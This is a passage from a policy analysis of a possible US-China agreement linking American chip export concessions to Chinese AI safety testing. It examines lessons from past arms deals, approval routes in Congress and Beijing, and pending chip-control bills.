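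Terms set in July would have treated China as nearly equal, but by the end of November Washington would have had reason to ask for more. American models were also improving quickly. CAISI's scores imply that the odds of solving a given task were about four times as high for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and the two models were released within about three months of each other.

Both governments can find evidence that their position will improve with time. McGuire expects tighter controls to lengthen the American lead, while Chinese state media say the lead is shrinking. If both governments believe their evidence, each will prefer to wait or to sign a short-term agreement. A short term also makes it less worthwhile for a Chinese laboratory to move its training.

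One remedy is to write terms that adjust as the technology changes. Unlike a fixed limit on training calculations, a rule requiring tests for the world's ten most capable models would not need rewriting every few months. China's draft export controls already use such a ranking. But the two sides would still have to renegotiate how much computing power the testing rule was worth.

### What a new president can abandon

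The Agreed Framework collapsed after George W. Bush succeeded Bill Clinton. Clinton's officials had wanted to build further agreements on it, but Bush ordered his own review, and several of his officials opposed the deal. American intelligence then found that North Korea was seeking technology to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb. John Bolton, a State Department official at the time, later called this finding "the hammer I had been looking for".

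In October 2002, Washington said that North Korean officials had admitted to the uranium program. The administration's first substantive response was to have the oil shipments suspended from December, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). On December 12, North Korea announced that it would restart the frozen plants. It expelled the inspectors at the end of the month and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on January 10, 2003.

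Washington punished North Korea for breaking its word, but the punishment also ended the plutonium freeze, which inspectors could see North Korea was still observing. Thomas Hubbard, a former American ambassador to South Korea, estimated that without the agreement North Korea could have had as many as 100 nuclear weapons by 2003. The Arms Control Association faults the administration for using the discovery of the enrichment program to abandon the deal when it could have demanded an end to the program. Opponents could answer that compensating North Korea for stopping one program while it pursued another would have rewarded cheating. The same arguments would apply if Washington caught China breaking one half of a linked AI deal.

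The Iran nuclear deal of July 2015 ended although inspectors had found no such breach. Iran accepted wider inspections and limits on enriched uranium in return for sanctions relief. It removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad before the main sanctions ended in January 2016. The deal did not cover Iran's ballistic missiles or its support for armed groups in the region, because Iran refused to negotiate over its missiles and the other governments put the nuclear danger first.

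Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal on May 8, 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping the limits. He objected to the subjects the deal left out and to the expiration dates on some nuclear limits. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year and began exceeding them in July 2019.

A broader deal would have answered some of Trump's complaints, but it would probably never have been signed. Two weeks after withdrawing, his administration published 12 demands that covered missiles and Iranian forces in Syria, and it backed them with severe sanctions. Iran rejected the demands despite that pressure, so there is little reason to think it would have accepted such terms in 2015. A broader deal would also have given each side more promises to accuse the other of breaking, and Trump would still have objected to the expiry dates.

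A later president could attack an AI deal limited to hacking tests in the same way, for ignoring Taiwan, military AI or the theft of American technology. Including those subjects would make the deal harder to reach, and a hostile successor might still reject it on other grounds.

### American chip policy as Beijing would see it

US policy on AI chips gives Beijing a more direct reason than Iran to doubt that Washington would keep a linked deal. American decisions on these chips changed several times in 20 months, according to Brookings, RANE and the law firm Pillsbury.

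| Date | American decision |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Blocked sales of Nvidia's H20, which earlier rules had allowed |
| July–August 2025 | Allowed the H20 again, for 15% of the revenue |
| September 2025 | Extended blacklist restrictions to companies' affiliates, then paused the rule in November |
| December 2025 | Announced that Nvidia could sell the stronger H200, for a 25% fee |
| January 2026 | Began reviewing H200 licenses case by case instead of presuming refusal |
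| November 2026 | Restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad |

Several of these changes favored China, but even those show that the policy can change. A Chinese commentator quoted in Geopolitechs' *To Buy or Not to Buy?* said that Washington could approve sales today and ban them again tomorrow, so depending on American chips would never be safe. *U.S. chip policy on China* (Moretti, 2026), an opinion article in a Chinese state magazine, calls this a "yes-then-no approach".

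The reason for the controls has changed too. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told The Wire China (2025) that strong chip controls "should not be up for negotiation", but the second Trump administration has negotiated over them. Beijing could reasonably conclude that a future president might refuse to do so, and might revoke any licenses that Trump had granted in exchange for safety tests.

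Beijing's conduct gives Washington similar doubts. After Washington cleared Nvidia's H20 chip for sale to China in July 2025, Chinese authorities told companies not to buy it. Xi has led China since 2012, so no change of leader has tested the promises it has made since then, but he can also change a policy without waiting for an election.

### When leaving costs too much

Linkage can also protect an agreement from these changes. Suppose a new president would gain 10 at once by ending a testing deal and values the tests at only 1 a year. At the same discount factor, leaving would give up future benefits worth 4, so the president would leave. If leaving would also interrupt rare earth shipments worth 2 a year, the loss would rise to 12, and the president would stay.

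Washington had little of this kind to lose under either the Agreed Framework or the Iran deal. American companies did little business in North Korea or Iran, and the oil for North Korea had become a burden as its yearly cost rose from about $30 million to more than $100 million.

The two governments have had stronger reasons to keep the 2025 trade truce. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, argues that China's rare earth controls frightened Washington into a "tech détente". He considers this a mistake that may sacrifice a long-term advantage, but it is evidence that China can restrain Washington by limiting something it needs. Both governments extended their pauses on trade measures on November 9, 2026. China's pause covered tariffs, port fees and measures against 27 American companies and organizations, according to Ma (2026), in *China extends pause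 on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*.

This protection lasts only while each side needs what the other supplies. If Washington found other sources of rare earths, it would lose less by leaving the deal.

A government can also weaken a deal without leaving it, even if it would suffer by leaving. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) renewed Washington's pause on the affiliates rule, effective November 9. Seven days later the same bureau announced the rule on remote access to chips. The truce did not cover that subject, so Washington could tighten its controls and still say that it had kept its word. To prevent this, a deal on computing power would need a promise not to add restrictions on the registered laboratories, with listed exceptions such as work for the Chinese armed forces.

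## Who would have to approve a deal in Washington and Beijing

An American promise not to tighten controls on registered Chinese laboratories would be worth little if Congress could override it. The political scientist Robert Putnam described this problem in 1988 as a two-level game. A leader negotiates both with a foreign government and with legislators, ministries, companies and voters at home, and can sign only what enough people at home will accept. Putnam called this range of acceptable agreements the leader's win-set. Two governments can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

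A small win-set, meaning that few possible deals could win approval at home, makes agreement less likely but can help a leader bargain. If Trump can show that the Senate would reject anything weaker than tests that American experts can repeat, Beijing has a reason to offer such tests. Xi cannot use this argument as easily, because few foreigners believe that anyone in China could overrule him.

Putnam also distinguished governments that break a promise on purpose from those that break it because they could not win approval at home. He called the second case involuntary defection, and it harms the other side just as much. Kissinger's trade agreement with Moscow collapsed partly because of involuntary defection, after Congress passed the Jackson-Vanik amendment.

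### How a package changes the vote at home

Suppose a president sends the Senate two treaties, one on how commanders use AI and one on testing civilian models. Of 100 senators, 45 support both, 15 only the military treaty, 15 only the civilian one, and 25 neither. Each treaty alone would get 60 votes, short of the required 67. A package of the two would get 75 votes if the 30 divided senators care more about the treaty they like, but only 45 if they care more about the one they dislike.

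Putnam's main example was the Bonn summit of 1978, where West Germany promised to stimulate its economy and the United States promised to let domestic oil prices rise to the world level. Each measure already had domestic supporters who were too weak to get it adopted alone. The bargain let them also argue that their country would get something in return. A chips-for-safety deal could similarly help Chinese researchers who already want stricter tests.

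Musgrave builds on Putnam with a model in which a president proposes a policy, and Congress and a foreign government can each veto it. He assumes that Congress is usually less generous to foreigners than the president is. AI chips fit this pattern, since Beijing wants looser controls, many in Congress want tighter ones, and Trump has stood between them. On chips alone, either Congress or Beijing would veto any change. If the president adds a second issue on which Beijing can offer Congress something, such as limits on Chinese AI hacking models, both may accept the package.

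The president benefits in this model because he decides which issues to combine. Nixon tied textiles to the return of Okinawa, but he refused to put the same pressure on Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea despite demands at home. Musgrave concludes that a president's power to resist linkage may matter more than his power to force it. The Trump administration resisted linkage in September when it kept chips out of the AI talks. Congress could limit that power by writing chip controls into law.

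### Four legal routes in the United States

| Route | Who approves | Earlier use | What it could carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the senators present | New START, 2010 | Binding limits on American forces or companies |
| Act of Congress | Both houses and the president, usually with 60 senators to end debate | The 1972 freeze on long-range missiles | The same limits, and money to carry them out |
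| Executive agreement | The president, using powers that the Constitution or existing laws give him | The 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea | Incident reports, and licenses that the law already allows |
| Non-binding statement | The president | The Lima statement, 2024 | Any promise, without legal force |

In 1972 Nixon split one arms bargain with the Soviet Union into two parts. He sent the limit on missile defenses to the Senate as a treaty and asked both houses to approve the five-year freeze on missiles by joint resolution. Henry Jackson, the senator behind the later trade amendment, used the vote on the freeze to add a demand that future treaties not leave the United States with smaller forces than the Soviet Union. A president could split a linked AI deal in the same way, but each vote would give Congress a chance to add terms.

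An act of Congress could also keep an AI treaty up to date. The Justice Department has concluded that Congress can authorize a president to substantially change American obligations under an existing treaty, including an arms control treaty. Washington could then revise a testing threshold without another two-thirds vote in the Senate.

Even a treaty might not bind the next president. A 2020 Justice Department opinion held that only the president can decide to withdraw from a treaty. Neither Congress nor the courts have to accept that opinion, and Congress later barred presidents from leaving NATO without its approval, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal*.

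The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 could not have won the 67 Senate votes needed to approve a treaty, and Barack Obama made it a non-binding text instead. Congress passed a law that let it vote to reject the deal, but 42 Democratic senators blocked that vote. A president therefore needs far fewer senators to protect a non-binding deal from rejection than to get a treaty approved. But a later president can leave a non-binding deal without Congress's approval, as Donald Trump did in 2018.

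American law limits the military restraints a president can agree to alone. A federal statute, *22 U.S.C. § 2573* (reproduced by Counsel Stack), bars the government from committing the country to a militarily significant cut or cap in its forces or weapons, except through a treaty or a further act of Congress. The Shenzhen understanding needed no vote because it was non-binding and created no obligation, but a binding cap on armed drone ships would almost certainly need one.

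The rule in the military-civilian swap that a named commander must check the evidence behind an AI system's advice is harder to classify. It does not limit any weapon, but it could slow an air campaign, which opponents could call a significant limit on the armed forces. A president could answer that the statute covers only actions taken under an act of Congress, and that he was acting as commander in chief. Courts usually avoid such disputes, so the outcome would depend on how strongly Congress objected. The president could also avoid the question by issuing the rule as an ordinary military order and telling Beijing about it, but he or his successor could then cancel it at any time.

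The reversed swap would require the government to test American models before release. Trump's June order only encourages companies to cooperate. But according to Brookings, his administration used export controls on June 12 to restrict foreign access to two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic responded by withdrawing its public model. The government has since lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limits the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. Export law gives a president some power to stop a particular release, but requiring all companies to routinely submit to tests and report incidents would take an act of Congress.

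### Chip concessions and the defense bill

Trump can make most chip concessions without a vote in Congress, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 leaves licensing to the executive branch. According to PBS News, by May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and similar chips from Nvidia and AMD to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested. Trump could license overseas data centers for Chinese laboratories in the same way, or withdraw the November rule that restricts them.

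Three bills in the annual defense package would change this. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* (2025) describes the first, the AI OVERWATCH Act, as an extension of the oversight Congress has had over arms sales since 1976. The Senate version adds an 18-month ban on selling the most advanced chips to China and other "countries of concern", according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The Chip Security Act would require tracking of chips abroad, and the MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines.

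| Concession to Beijing | What the president can do now | What would change under the bills |
|---|---|---|
| H200 and similar chips | License them case by case | The Commerce Department would have to certify each sale to Congress, which would have 30 days to object |
| Chips of Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation | License them | No sales for 18 months |
| Rented computing power abroad | License the data centers, or withdraw the November rule | Congress would write limits on remote access into law |
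| Chipmaking machines | Ease American controls | Limits on sales would be law, and foreign companies would need American permission to service restricted machines |

The 30-day review would constrain Trump much less than the ban. In the House version, Congress could stop a sale only by passing a joint resolution, which the president could veto. Congress has never blocked an arms sale this way, and Trump vetoed three such attempts in 2019. He could not lift the ban by issuing a license. If he signed it in December, it would last until about June 2028 and probably rule out the B30A, the Blackwell chip that Washington might have offered next.

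The effect on rented computing power matters most because access to it is the most promising concession in a chips-for-safety deal. Banks's summary refers to remote access by "unauthorized parties", which might leave room to authorize laboratories that register and accept tests. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes separate language on remote access that Senator Dave McCormick backs. A deal on computing power would depend on whether the final text lets a president make exceptions, which is unknown.

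On December 3, Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for the bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last the bills needed before they could be added to the defense package, which negotiators expected to release within days. Congress still has to vote on the package. A veto would be risky for Trump, since Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century and overrode his veto of one in January 2021.

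The bills could still help Trump in Miami. He could tell Xi that Congress is about to close off China's access to computing power and that a quick promise on hacking tests might persuade lawmakers to allow an exception. But Beijing denounced the three measures in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). It might see an offer made under that deadline as the kind of pressure it has refused to reward before.

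### What Obama promised for New START

Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed the New START treaty in April 2010, limiting each country to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads. Obama's party and its allies held only 58 Senate seats, so he needed Republican votes. Senator Jon Kyl, who led the Republicans on the issue, argued that Washington should not cut its arsenal without repairing the aging laboratories and factories that maintained it.

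The administration offered a side payment, a benefit meant to win over people who would otherwise oppose the deal. In May it promised $80 billion over ten years for the weapons complex and more than $100 billion for missiles, submarines and bombers. In November it raised the amount for the weapons complex to more than $85 billion. Obama also assured senators that the treaty would not limit American missile defense plans.

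The Senate approved the treaty on December 22 by 71 votes to 26. With 97 senators voting, it needed 65, so the 13 Republicans who voted yes decided the result. They included both senators from Tennessee, where the government planned a new uranium plant. Kyl, who had negotiated the side payment, voted no despite having won most of the money he asked for, but the payment brought over enough of his colleagues for the treaty to pass.

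Obama could not fully keep the promise either. Congress gave the weapons complex about $400 million less than he requested for 2012, and his administration postponed a plutonium laboratory in New Mexico. By then the treaty was in force, so the Republicans who had voted for it could not withdraw their votes.

A side payment for an AI deal might cost less money than the one for New START. Washington could pair licenses for rented computing power with the location tracking in the Chip Security Act. Lawmakers who want to stop smuggling would get a law they already support, and tracking would also help check what the data centers were doing. But New START's opponents wanted something compatible with the treaty, while many critics of chip sales object to the concession itself, which tracking would not change.

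### Companies, the Pentagon and the public

Chipmakers would gain the most from a chips-for-safety deal, but they have become poor allies for anyone seeking one. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, got a similar chip measure removed from the defense bill. Nvidia and AMD lobbied against the new provisions in September 2026 (Mills, 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). Since then Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has admitted to senators that smugglers take computers containing its chips into China. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he also acknowledged a $25 million donation toward Trump's White House ballroom and an affair with a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that Nvidia is investigating over possible smuggling. Huang's closeness to Trump may help him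 with the president, but it would make any deal that Nvidia profits from easier to attack.

Opposition to chip sales crosses party lines. Scott told the hearing that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's leading Democrat, backs all three bills. Democratic leaders in the Senate also pressed Trump over his dealings with Xi during the September summit (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). American AI laboratories would probably like one half of such a deal and dislike the other. The head of Anthropic, for example, has called for a slowdown, but his company wants tighter chip controls.

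The military-civilian swap would avoid the fight over chips but would provoke the Pentagon. When the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over military use of Claude, the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually given to suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued. Hours after their talks collapsed, OpenAI announced a Pentagon contract that it said included similar principles because they matched existing law and policy. If the Pentagon objected mainly to a company setting the terms, it might object just as strongly to Beijing helping to set them.

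The armed forces' opinion would also influence senators. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Admiral Mike Mullen, publicly supported New START, which made it somewhat easier politically for Republicans to vote yes. A treaty on military AI would be hard to ratify without similar support. A commitment to human control of nuclear weapons would be easier to approve, because Congress wrote that principle into defense policy in December 2024.

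Under the reversed swap, opposition would come instead from the AI companies and a White House that does not want new guardrails. An umbrella agreement would affect chip policy, commanders and companies at once. It might attract lawmakers who care mostly about cyberattacks or model theft, but anyone who opposed one part would have a reason to vote against the whole agreement. In the earlier example, that kind of opposition cut support from 60 votes for each treaty to 45 for the package.

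Voters seem to support AI safety rules more than Washington does. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. The question did not mention China or chips. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, says Americans do not want their AI to help China's military expansion. Both views can be popular, but a chips-for-safety deal would force voters to choose between them.

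### How Beijing ratifies and who decides

In China, the State Council, or cabinet, concludes treaties. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's smaller permanent body, ratifies the most important ones, including political treaties and those that conflict with existing Chinese law. The Communist Party controls both bodies, so a text that Xi supports would almost certainly pass. Beijing rejects treaties by delaying ratification. For example, it signed the treaty banning nuclear tests in 1996 and still has not ratified it. The US Senate rejected the same treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48.

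Beijing could carry out much of a deal without ratifying anything. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to assess their services and register them with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Officials could add a hacking test to that process, which deals mainly with political content. They would also have to cover models published for download abroad, which the draft export controls mostly exempt.

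The important decisions are made earlier, inside the Party. Xi heads its commissions on foreign affairs and cyberspace, as well as the one that commands the armed forces. Under him, Vice Premier He Lifeng handles trade, Wang Yi handles diplomacy, and several ministries share AI policy. No single official or ministry below Xi would be responsible for a chips-for-safety deal, so it would probably need his personal attention. If Cai Qi, the senior Party leader mentioned in rumors over the summer, did take over the AI dialogue, he could settle disputes among ministries that a diplomat could not. No public document shows how these offices have divided the work or whether they have discussed such a deal.

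### The Chinese armed forces and the laboratories

The People's Liberation Army answers to the Party's Central Military Commission, not to the ministries that negotiate on AI. Published accounts of China's delegation to the 2024 Geneva talks mention diplomats and civilian agencies but no military officers. A foreign ministry official could therefore promise a military restraint without any authority over the people who would carry it out.

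Xi chairs the commission, and by January 2026 investigations and expulsions had left only him and one other of the seven members appointed in 2022. Few generals can now oppose him openly. But the purge has also removed senior officers who would turn a political promise into orders, training and exercises, and it may make those who remain reluctant to report that units are ignoring a rule. Outsiders do not know what the armed forces think of the Shenzhen understanding. Beijing's public account left it out, possibly because the military objected, or possibly because Beijing preferred vaguer wording.

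Laboratories that rely on releasing open-weight models have more to lose from a civilian restraint. Brookings notes that almost all Chinese models are open, and that companies use this to build their models into other countries' technology. A foreign company that would not send its data to a server in China may still run a downloaded Chinese model on its own machines. Open models can bring paying customers to Alibaba's cloud services, and smaller developers such as Moonshot depend on them for attention and investment.

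Chinese AI companies cannot block a deal by lobbying legislators or suing the government, as American companies can. Chinese regulators showed their power over such companies when they ordered Meta and Manus to cancel Meta's purchase of Manus. But officials, like the companies, want Chinese models to spread, so the companies do not need to persuade a hostile government. They could also comply slowly or publish nearly everything except the restricted parameters, much as Chinese companies sold missile parts after Beijing had promised not to export whole missiles.

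A deal on rented computing power would benefit many of the Chinese companies it restricted. Moonshot would accept limits on publishing models that were good at hacking, but could keep training abroad instead of waiting a year or more between major releases. Huawei would gain nothing and might lose customers for its chips. The American concession would therefore help Beijing win support at home, but the US president would still have to offer Congress something to win its support.
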